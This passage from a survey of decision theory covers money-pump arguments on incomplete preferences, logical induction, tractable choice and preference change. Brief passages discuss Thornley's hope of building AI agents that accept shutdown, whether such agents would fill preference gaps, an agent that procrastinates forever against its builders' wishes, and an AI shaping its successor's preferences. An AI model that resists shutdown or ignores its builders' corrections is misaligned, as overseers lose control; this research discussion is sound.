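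An agent that adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it is safe from exploitation by construction. The proofs assume finitely many steps, stable preferences and a single probability function. They do not assume transitivity, only that no chain of preferences and indifferences containing a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Petersen also shows that an agent that predicts its own choices can still miss out without the tie-breaking condition, so the result depends on the agent's history.

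### Does the rule complete the preferences?

An agent that avoids exploitation in this way might still eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, because each choice could restrict later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling.

We can test this on Sartre's student. His two utility functions assign 11 and 4 to the more useful post with the Free French, and 5 and 8 to staying with his mother. Suppose a coin toss decides which post is open to him. If it lands heads, he can take the more useful post, and if it lands tails, he can take only a worse one, worth 9 and 2. He cannot rank either post against staying.

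| Plan | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave for either post | 10 | 3 |
| Leave only for the better post | 8 | 6 |
| Leave only for the worse post | 7 | 5 |
| Stay either way | 5 | 8 |

If he decided only after the toss, he might leave for the worse post but stay if offered the better one. If he planned ahead, he would reject that plan, because leaving only for the better post is superior under both functions. Each of the other three plans is best for some fixed weight on u₁. Always leaving is best when the weight is above 0.6, leaving only for the better post when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and always staying when it is below 0.4. In general, when an agent has finitely many utility functions and may randomise, every plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted average of them. An agent that plans all its choices in advance therefore acts as some agent with complete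 preferences would.

John Wentworth similarly objected that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that several plans were permissible and the agent still has no preference among them. For example, a mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but if we put it back at the start, it might go to the water.

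Both descriptions are correct. Petersen's description matters for predicting what the agent would do if it started again, or whether it would pay to switch plans. But the weights that fit the chosen plan are often enough to predict the rest of a single run.

Thornley describes a pattern of behaviour that complete preferences over the objects cannot produce. An agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps it back, and then refuses to swap the egg for the album plus $1. If the first two swaps show indifference, the agent should have accepted the third for the extra dollar. A critic replied that the agent might have preferred the egg all along and taken a roundabout route to it. Repeated runs with different endings would rule out that explanation, though a single run cannot.

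Unexpected offers create a more direct form of trammelling. Suppose the agent gives up the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and is then offered the egg minus $1 in exchange for the album. It cannot rank the album against the egg minus $1, but the rule now requires it to keep the album. Petersen proves that this effect is limited if options fall into separate classes, where each option is comparable to every other option in its class and to none outside it. The agent then always remains free to choose between the best options of the different classes.

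This condition is very demanding. If the egg came with a million dollars, the agent would probably prefer it to the album. The egg with the million is then comparable to both the plain egg and the album, but those two are still not comparable to each other. The options therefore do not divide into separate classes, and Petersen's limit does not apply to the agent. Most ordinary gaps in preference are like this.

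### The cost of remembering

An expected utility maximiser that knows its current options can ignore the ones it refused, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy must take them into account. If two agents following the policy have the same preferences and hold identical albums, only the one that gave up an egg must refuse the egg minus $1.

This policy takes little memory. If the agent turned down two options and prefers one to the other, it can forget the worse one, because the better one already rules out everything the worse one would. Alternatively, it can store a plan. If the agent's memory fails, or a copy takes over without its records, an exploiter could complete the money pump.

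Some theorists change the rule for single choices instead. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) refines a rule of Caspar Hare's by considering every coherent way to complete an agent's preferences. The refined rule is immune to a weak money pump that Martin Peterson proposed in 2015.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga gave a parallel argument against imprecise beliefs in 2010. Suppose an agent cares only about money, and its probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers it two bets in quick succession, and the agent knows that both are coming.

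| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Range of expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5.00 to $12.50 |
| Second | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10.00 |
| Both together | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5.00 |

The agent cannot rank either bet against refusing it, so it may refuse the first and then the second, giving up a guaranteed $5. An agent with a single probability for rain never refuses both, because it has reason to refuse the first bet only if that probability is at least 60%, and the second only if it is at most 40%. Elga's argument requires only that an agent with incomplete preferences may refuse both bets, but one that follows inertia and judges each bet on its own always does.

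The planning reply also applies here. An agent that compares plans sees that accepting both bets beats refusing both, so if it refuses the first it must accept the second. Elga objects that the agent cares only about money, and having refused the first bet doesn't change what the second will pay. Gustafsson and Thornley have the same disagreement about sunk costs. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied to Elga in 2014 that his assumptions about sequential choice are too strong, and that agents with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices.

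One can also deny that missing a sure gain is as bad as suffering a sure loss. Gustafsson relies on this difference when defending money-pump arguments against an objection about infinite series of trades. In such a series, someone pays you more and more for as long as you keep accepting, but takes everything back if you never stop. Whenever you stop, you miss a sure gain from going on. Even a perfect expected utility maximiser can't avoid this, so Gustafsson counts only paying for something you could have kept as a sign of irrationality. By that standard, Elga's agent has done nothing wrong. Elga could still say that missing a sure gain is irrational when there are only two offers.

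### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth no longer defends the veto committee as a stable model of an agent. He and David Lorell argue that its members have a reason to give up some of their vetoes. In the pizza example, John ranks anchovy below both pepperoni and mushroom, and David ranks it above both. The pair now get three chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one. The menu also includes sausage, which both like best, and cheese, which both like least.

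John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. Together they then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain from the contract depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that a third of the time they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and two thirds of the time they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, they end up with mushroom a third of the time and anchovy two thirds of the time. The full contract would give them anchovy a third of the time and pepperoni two thirds, which David might dislike because he loses so much anchovy. But if David gives up his veto only half the time, they still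 have anchovy two thirds of the time and get pepperoni instead of mushroom in the remaining third, so both are better off.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They acknowledge some gaps in the argument. For example, the members must agree on how likely each offer is, and the proof needs adjusting when some trades never come up.

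Thornley objects that the committee loses out only because its veto rule is short-sighted: the committee turns down every swap that some member dislikes, even if a better one will follow. An agent that looks ahead and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make both swaps without any contract. If it does not know about the later offer, it will not notice what it missed and has no reason to change its preferences. On this view, the argument shows only that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

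Completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face two situations. In one, taking B would later let it swap B for A+. In the other, taking A would later let it swap A for B+. If it always takes A, it misses A+ in the first situation, and if it always takes B, it misses B+ in the second. Either way, half the time it does worse than it could have.

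Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. The pizza offers are random, so the agent cannot foresee a definite sequence of swaps. Thornley extended the rule by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If swapping mushroom for anchovy gives the agent a 50% chance of later being offered pepperoni, it compares mushroom with an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy. It swaps if it prefers the lottery, and may either swap or keep mushroom if it cannot rank the two.

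Another critic argued that the agent should always swap in this case, because the result is either better than mushroom or unranked against it. Thornley showed that this principle produces a cycle of preferences. It ranks A above a coin toss between A− and B+, that toss above B, B above a coin toss between B− and A+, and that toss above A. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends a safer principle, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. This does not settle the pizza case, because the agent does not prefer anchovy to mushroom.

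The contracts argument is still a reason not to pick at random. If the student could also take a job near home, worth 8.5 under one function and 7 under the other, it would be better under both than a coin toss between the more useful post and staying, although he cannot rank it against either option alone. He can avoid such coin tosses by treating random picks as plans and discarding any that are worse than another plan under both functions, which doesn't require him to rank the three options.

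An agent that can avoid losses despite gaps in its preferences may still be willing to fill those gaps. Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that accept shutdown, concedes that an agent might not mind doing so. If it comes to prefer the egg to the album, it will choose the egg, which it does not now consider worse. Timothy L. Williamson argues that such agents will often want to keep their gaps, because a new preference can change how they choose between other options in ways they now consider bad. Thornley did not find a short version of this argument convincing.

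### What follows for artificial agents

Bales concludes that the argument for expected utility maximisation fails, but for a different reason from Thornley's. He suspects in a footnote that the money pump for completeness succeeds as a guide to how advanced AI will behave, though he does not argue for this. He objects to premise 1 because nobody has a true money pump for continuity. An AI system that gives infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, and it is not clear that an exploiter could profit from this.

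He also rejects premise 2. Companies face fierce competition, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences even when no member has them. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, which suggests that the cycles do little harm or that voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence may not bring agents closer to the axioms either, since many animals satisfy them more closely than humans do.

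Bales argues that protection from money pumps is less valuable than it seems. An agent loses nothing to a pump that nobody sets up. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent can also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Becoming consistent also takes effort that could have gone into other abilities, and exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world.

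An AI system that builds its own successor has a further reason not to make the successor's preferences consistent. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It might then pay to get A instead of C, which its maker would regard as paying for a worse result.

Bales still expects competitive pressure to push advanced AI towards approximately maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that the AI often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. Knowing this would reveal little without some knowledge of the AI's goals, since an unrestricted utility function can fit any behaviour. He recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and informal accounts of goals.

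This allows for capable agents with incomplete preferences, but does not show that they are likely. Some critics of Petersen's result now argue from simplicity instead. They say that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build an equally capable agent with complete ones, which would often be simpler because it would not need a special rule for settling its choices. Bales's point about computation counts against this argument, since complete preferences must cover every pair of options the agent could meet. Gustafsson answers that an agent needs only a procedure for ranking options when they come up, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

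## Preferences of an agent that has not finished reasoning

An agent with a procedure for ranking options may have to act before the procedure has finished. A chess player knows the rules and wants to win, which is enough in principle to work out her best move. With ten minutes on the clock, she instead estimates how good each position is, and her estimates change as she thinks, although she learns nothing new about the board. The expected utility model leaves out this kind of change because it assumes that the agent can put a value on every outcome and already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

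### Utility as a function of complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the name "reductive utility" for a picture of rational agents that makes three assumptions:

1. The agent's beliefs are about which possible world is the real one, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A utility function assigns a number to each of these worlds.
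3. The function is computable. Given a description of a world and a margin of error, a program can print the world's utility to within that margin and then stop.

The third assumption may not be as harmless as it looks, because an agent might be able to evaluate gambles or events without being able to evaluate whole worlds. It looks harmless because an agent apparently cannot use a utility function it cannot calculate. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild argues that people, other animals and perhaps some algorithms are most likely limited to what a computer can calculate, so it is worth asking when an agent's utility function is computable. But Lopez-Wild only requires a program that evaluates gambles or events.

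Demski, an AI researcher, objects to defining an agent's preferences in terms of physics. If a person values beauty, a utility function over arrangements of quarks has to include a way to detect beauty in those arrangements. It also has to change whenever physical theory does. Yet people who liked warm rooms did not have to revise that preference when physicists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid. Demski would rather define preferences in terms of what the agent can think about. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience.

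Computability also rules out some simple preferences. A program that stops has read only finitely many facts about the world, so all the remaining facts together can make almost no difference to the utility it outputs. Demski's button example, described below, involves a preference that violates this condition.

### The desirability of propositions

Demski's alternative draws on a theory that Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put into axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces it with one of Savage's examples, a refreshing swim with friends. Savage treated the swim as an outcome with a value of its own, but how much a swimmer wants it depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp and drown. Broome argues that the same is true of anything a person could want.

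Jeffrey therefore assigned probability and desirability to the same objects, namely propositions such as "I have a swim". If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the swimmer's estimates are as follows.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She swims and has no cramp | 0.45 | 10 |
| She swims, gets cramp and survives | 0.049 | 0 |
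| She swims, gets cramp and drowns | 0.001 | −1,000 |

The last two rows combine into "she swims and gets cramp", which has a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of −1/0.05 = −20. Combining this with the first row gives the swim a desirability of (4.5 − 1)/0.5 = 7. Averaging all three rows at once also gives 7.

The swimmer can judge directly that a swim with cramp is worth −20, without starting from the most detailed rows or thinking about drowning. If she later does think about drowning, she can use the formula to check whether her new estimates fit the old one. The formula requires only that the agent's estimates agree with one another. It does not depend on complete worlds, whose values define all other values in the reductive picture. Bolker's axioms even exclude complete worlds, because they assume that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones.

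Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Bolker's require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, so the theory does not cover Sartre's student. Two further axioms replace the independence axiom. One of them, the averaging axiom, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B. It is weaker than independence because each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

The impartiality axiom lets us compare probabilities. Suppose propositions A and B both have desirability 10, and a proposition C has probability 0.2 and desirability 0. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability 6. We can therefore infer from the agent's preference for "B or C" that B is more likely than A. The axiom requires this test of whether A and B are equally likely to give the same result whichever C we use.

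Preferences over propositions reveal less about beliefs than Savage's bets do. An agent might expect good news worth 1 or bad news worth −1, with equal probability, and regard nothing as better than the good news or worse than the bad. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + des/2, where des is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The good news then has a probability of 75% and a desirability of 2/3, and the bad news has a probability of 25% and a desirability of −2. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences which of the two descriptions is correct.

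Another objection comes from causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause. Desirability in Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. News that a woman is not going to see a doctor might be good news about her health, because sick people see doctors more often, but staying at home does not make her healthier. Broome allows that this may be a sound objection to the theory as an account of how to decide, but thinks it does not affect the theory as an account of how to value things.

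### A utility that no program can compute

In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10.

We can write a complete history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose a program could compute the utility of every such history to within 1. Given the string of zeros, it must print a number within 1 of −10 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. But it would print the same number for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, which is worth 10. So no program can compute this utility function, and the reductive picture excludes this preference even though we can describe it in one sentence.

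An agent that tracks only propositions doesn't have this difficulty. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ to pressing it on day n. The days after day k have a total initial probability of (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹, and never pressing has 1/2, so after k days without a press the chance of ever pressing is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). The averaging formula then gives the expected value.

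| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each update takes one line of arithmetic. Pressing immediately is worth 10, more than any value in the table, so an agent free to choose would press on the first day.

The arithmetic is easy because the starting probabilities are simple, as Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a review of Demski's essay. Suppose someone writes a random computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can simulate any number of days. But the chance that the machine ever presses the button is the chance that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute it. The agent therefore cannot calculate the expected value, even though it never considers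 a complete history.

Another critic suggested a trivially computable utility function with only two inputs, "the agent presses the button at some point" and "it never does". Demski answered that the agent can observe only whether it has pressed the button so far. With the two-input function, the difficulty lies entirely in assigning a probability to an eventual press, as it does in Kosoy's example. Both exchanges suggest that a limited agent needs a way to assign reasonable probabilities to facts it cannot work out.

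### Beliefs that change through thought alone

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about facts it could work out by reasoning. We can learn the result of a hidden coin toss only by observation, but we can work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even by reasoning alone. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit.

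Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer a partial solution, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Every sentence in a formal language has a price between $0 and $1. One share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A slow process publishes theorems day after day.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at the current prices.
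4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none. At each date, we value its shares in every way that is consistent with the theorems published so far.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit if its strategy can be generated in polynomial time. For example, a logical inductor cannot keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever if the theorem appears on day 10. A trader could buy one share a day, risking at most $5 before then and gaining 50 cents on every share afterwards.

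Many other properties follow from this requirement. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Long before its prices converge, a logical inductor learns patterns that it cannot yet prove. For example, if a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run on successive inputs, the inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs well before it could finish running the program. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each late digit being a 7.

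Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor. For any trader, there are prices at which it would neither buy nor sell. Each day, the algorithm combines a larger number of traders into one and sets prices at which this combined trader would not trade.

The requirement is similar to those in the money-pump and Dutch book arguments, but weaker. In the usual Dutch book argument, a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can make a guaranteed profit, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against strategies that are quick to compute. They call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees may take a very long time to apply. It also has no way to decide what is worth thinking about.

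### Value estimates in place of a utility function

If an agent's beliefs can change through thought, its estimates of value can too. In a talk on the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. A reasoner might give it a probability of 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% with unlimited time. For that reasoner, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would fall in value from $10 to $1 and then to nothing, without any new observation.

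Demski proposes replacing the utility function with what Garrabrant and colleagues call a logically uncertain variable. This is a quantity that a formula defines but whose value the agent may not know. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the market gives an estimate

E(X) ≈ (1/k) × [price of "X > 0" + price of "X > 1/k" + … + price of "X > (k−1)/k"].

Suppose X measures how well a plan would turn out, and k is 4. If the four prices are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the agent estimates the plan's value at about 0.55. Further thought might raise the third price from 0.4 to 0.6, which would raise the estimate from 0.55 to 0.6. The agent still wants the same thing for its own sake, because the same formula defines X. It may revise its estimates in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit.

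Demski admits that such an agent can still fail badly. Suppose that pressing the button collects a prize of $100 that grows by 10% a day, and that the agent gets nothing if it never presses. Each day, waiting looks better than pressing if the agent is more than 91% sure that it will eventually press. An agent that remains 95% sure will therefore wait forever, and no finite number of delays can disprove its belief that it will eventually press. Logical induction guarantees accurate beliefs about statements that could eventually be proved or disproved, but not about whether a program that is still running will ever stop. An agent can therefore satisfy every requirement of the theory and still procrastinate forever.

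Demski compares the agent's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is also logically consistent. The agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can and reached the wrong conclusion. Demski regards this as an alignment problem, since people who built such a system might strongly object to its behaviour. If they told it to press the button now, it would need some way to learn from that.

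### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy agrees that an agent should not need a new utility function every time its theory of physics improves, but thinks Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that an agent that follows these rules does well. Demski believes logical induction can provide all this but has not shown that it does.

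Kosoy also denies that the problem is a reason to give up utility functions. A designer could define one over familiar things such as people and let the agent learn the physics underlying them. Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism takes this approach, although Kosoy concedes that it has drawbacks.

Demski had replied to an earlier version of this proposal that people do not value things in a single vocabulary. Someone may think about society partly as a classical economist would and partly as a hippie would, and these ways of thinking are largely about different things. Reconciling them takes philosophical work that may never be finished, so there may never be a final list of things for a utility function to be about. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, that an AI system should learn how they change, and that there is no reason to expect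 principles of rationality to predict those changes.

Kosoy and Demski also disagree about whether anybody needs a utility function that no program can compute. Kosoy finds such functions poorly motivated and would rather understand the simpler, computable case first. These functions can also leave an agent without a best policy. The growing prize has no best policy because, whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better. Demski wants a theory broad enough to allow preferences that people might really have, and would settle for a limit on how much the agent loses through its mistakes. Nobody has proved such a limit for these agents.

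Demski later called the contrast with reductive utility a "false dichotomy" that combined several separate points. An agent can have beliefs and values about propositions whether or not they derive from a computable function of worlds. Separating these points helps Demski's case because the argument for assigning values to propositions is stronger than the argument for uncomputable utilities. The former applies to ordinary cases, such as a swim, whereas the latter depends on endless histories and an agent that might put off a task forever.

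### An agent that ranks programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, begin with a language, which Kosoy found missing in Demski's proposal. They point out that real choices do not come with a list of states and outcomes. An investor chooses between descriptions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank". Their language has a finite number of yes-or-no tests and basic choices, which combine into short programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". The agent has preferences over these programs.

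The main axiom, called cancellation, compares two lists of programs. Suppose that however the tests turn out, both lists lead to the same basic choices, each the same number of times. Then the agent must not prefer every program in the first list to its counterpart in the second. Consider a commuter with these four programs:

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | If it rains, taxi; otherwise walk | If it rains, bus; otherwise walk |
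| Second pair | If it rains, bus; otherwise cycle | If it rains, taxi; otherwise cycle |

Each list yields one taxi and one bus in rain, and one walk and one cycle ride in dry weather. So if the commuter ranks the first program in the top row at least as high as the second, she must rank the taxi program in the bottom row at least as high as the bus program. Her ranking of taxis and buses in the rain cannot depend on what she would do in dry weather. Savage's Sure Thing Principle has the same effect, but here we can state the requirement without mentioning states of the world.

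Preferences satisfy a version of this axiom if and only if we can construct states, outcomes and a set of probability–utility pairs that represent the preferences by unanimity. If the preferences are complete, a single pair is enough.

If the preferences are incomplete, the answers to the tests may not be enough to define the states. Blume and colleagues let each state also include one way of completing the agent's ranking, so the agent is uncertain about its own preferences as well as about the weather. Working out a preference is then a kind of learning. If the commuter thinks it over and decides she prefers the taxi to the bus, we get her new ranking by conditioning the original probabilities on that fact.

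A model in which agents rank descriptions can also represent an agent that has not noticed that two descriptions mean the same thing. In a well-known experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share who preferred radiation was 18% when the outcomes were given as survival rates and 44% when the same outcomes were given as death rates. In the language of programs, "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" are two different tests, and an agent treats them as equivalent only if its theory of the world implies that they are. Blume and colleagues extend the model to agents that overlook purely logical equivalences, so it also covers reasoners with limited time.

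This flexibility can leave us knowing very little about what an agent believes. Suppose an agent has one test and two basic choices, a and b. It ranks a first, then "if the test succeeds, a; otherwise b", then "if the test succeeds, b; otherwise a", and b last. Any probability above 1/2 for the test's success fits this ranking. The model also takes the agent's theory of the world as given and does not describe how the agent would discover that two tests are equivalent. Logical induction describes how a reasoner might discover such things, but not how it would choose actions.

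### Utility functions that are too hard to maximise

Even an agent that can evaluate any outcome may not have time to find the best one. An investor who must pick one of two options for each of 30 assets has 1,073,741,824 combinations to choose from. If the value of her portfolio is the sum of separate values for each asset, she can make each choice separately and needs only 60 evaluations. If she is averse to risk and cares about her total income, how much risk she should take with one asset depends on the others.

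Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions an agent can maximise when it has many such decisions to make. A pattern of choice is tractable if a computer could produce it in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Camara first considers agents that treat all the decisions alike, as an investor may if a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. If P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have no fast solution even though their answers are easy to check, then maximising expected utility is tractable for such an agent only if

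u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

Adding a mild limit on computing time to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms implies that an investor who cares only about her total income must be indifferent to risk. The axioms alone allow any attitude to risk, so the limit rules out most of the preferences they permit.

Agents that do not treat all their decisions alike have slightly more freedom. For example, a consumer may be choosing where to live and what to buy. Her needs for sunscreen and a winter coat both depend on where she lives, but not otherwise on each other. She can therefore choose each product separately for each place, then compare the places. With five places and 20 products in two versions each, she needs to evaluate 200 combinations of place and product version rather than all 5,242,880 complete plans. Under a stronger conjecture about computation, Camara proves that maximisation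 is tractable only if links of this kind between decisions are sufficiently sparse.

An agent whose real goal has too many links to maximise tractably could maximise a simpler utility function instead, or use a method that finds good but imperfect solutions to the original problem. Assuming another standard conjecture, Camara proves that for many goals, no tractable agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however small. Yet other tractable methods guarantee at least half of that payoff. Some choose greedily and violate continuity, while others choose at random. An observer would conclude that an agent using these methods breaks the axioms, but it does better by its own standards than any agent with equally limited time that obeys them.

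This weakens the argument that capable agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility, because for such goals obeying the axioms can itself be a serious mistake. The result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers this objection with the example of a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. Someone without a year to spare could reasonably stop after a minute and accept a worse option in the remaining cases, but this violates the axioms, which require the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the definition of rationality needs to change. Camara's theorems are compatible with an agent that comes close to maximising expected utility in most of the situations it meets, which is what Bales expects of advanced AI.

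## Preferences that are revised by new options, reasons and time

Models of limited reasoning usually let further thought change how good an agent expects an option to be, but not what the agent wants for its own sake. Some changes of preference seem to involve more than revised expectations. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a diner who has never heard of turmeric, doesn't much like soup and would rather eat fish. She then tastes a delicious soup and learns that it contains turmeric. From then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish, but still prefers fish to soup without it.

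An expected utility theorist could reply that the diner only learned something. Perhaps she would always have liked turmeric, and her preference for fish rested on a false belief about how good soup can be. This would require her utility function to have covered soup with turmeric before she had any idea of turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues deny that anyone can want something they have no idea of. The modeller also cannot just add the new meals to the list with their own utilities, because an old preference changes as well. The diner used to prefer fish to soup in general, and now she prefers it only when there is no turmeric.

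Bargaining games raise the same difficulty. In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, a player can promise wheat later in return for a trade now, on condition that the other player doesn't block her. Such promises can carry any conditions, so players can't list every possible offer in advance and have to form preferences about offers as they come.

Tastes can also change without any discovery. People who give up meat for their health may miss bacon at first and gradually lose their taste for it.

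### Changing as little as possible

An agent who acquires a new preference may have to give up old ones to stay consistent. In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a theory of how to do this, modelled on an earlier theory of belief revision. The agent accepts the new preference and changes as little else as consistency allows. The theory also covers losing a preference, gaining an option and losing an option.

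Suppose the traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam spends a weekend in Amsterdam and comes to prefer it to Cardiff. She can't keep both of her other preferences, because by transitivity they put Cardiff above Amsterdam. Three complete, strict rankings are consistent with her new preference.

| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | 2 |
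| Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | 2 |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 3 |

Counting reversals rules out the last ranking but leaves the others tied. Hansson's theory lets the modeller mark some options as loosened, so that they move before the rest. The traveller's weekend concerned Amsterdam, so it makes sense to loosen Amsterdam. Amsterdam then goes to the top, and Cardiff stays above Bangkok. However, the theory does not determine which options to loosen.

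Minimal change makes sense for an agent that has put effort into working out its preferences and has made plans around them. It is less convincing as a description of people, since a religious convert may change many preferences at once.

Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu developed logics in which events change an agent's preference ranking. If a friend suggests soup, the diner deletes every judgement that a meal with fish is at least as good as a meal with soup. If she was indifferent, she now prefers soup. If she preferred fish, she no longer ranks the two, which leaves a gap in her preferences. A command instead puts every meal with soup above every meal with fish and keeps the order within each group. Cadilhac and colleagues object that such operations only reorder a fixed set of outcomes. To model the diner, the theorist would have to include turmeric from the start, and in a game like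 *Catan* no theorist could include everything.

### Networks of conditional preferences

Cadilhac and colleagues build their system on conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out in 2004. A CP-net lists the features of an outcome and records what the agent prefers for each one, given the other features that preference depends on. For example, a passenger flying from Paris to Hong Kong prefers to travel by day. She would like a stop on a day flight but would rather fly nonstop at night.

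Two rules turn the network into a ranking. An outcome is worse if it violates more of the agent's preferences. If two outcomes violate equally many, the one that violates a preference on which others depend is worse. The passenger's best option is therefore a day flight with a stop, followed by a nonstop day flight, a nonstop night flight and a night flight with a stop.

CP-nets save a lot of space. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, but if the preference about each feature depends on at most two others, the network needs at most 40 entries. To find the best outcome, the agent starts with the features that depend on nothing else and picks the preferred value of each feature in turn.

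The diner's discovery changes her network as follows:

1. She starts with two preferences, coffee over tea and fish over soup. Her best meal is fish with coffee.
2. She discovers turmeric and wine, which become new features in the network.
3. She forms new preferences. She would rather have turmeric than not, and with turmeric she prefers soup to fish. She likes white wine with fish and red wine with soup.
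4. Her old preference for fish covered all meals, so it conflicts with the new preference about meals with turmeric. She gives it up for those meals and keeps it for the rest.
5. None of this bears on coffee and tea, so that preference stays. Her choice of wine depends on the meal, but the meal does not depend on the wine, so discovering wine overturns nothing.
6. Her best meal is now soup with turmeric, red wine and coffee.

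This network simplifies the story by ranking fish with turmeric above fish without it, although the diner finds that turmeric does not go with fish. Correcting this would require her preference about turmeric to depend on the meal. Her preference about the meal already depends on turmeric, so the network would then contain a loop. The simple method for finding the best outcome does not work on networks with such loops.

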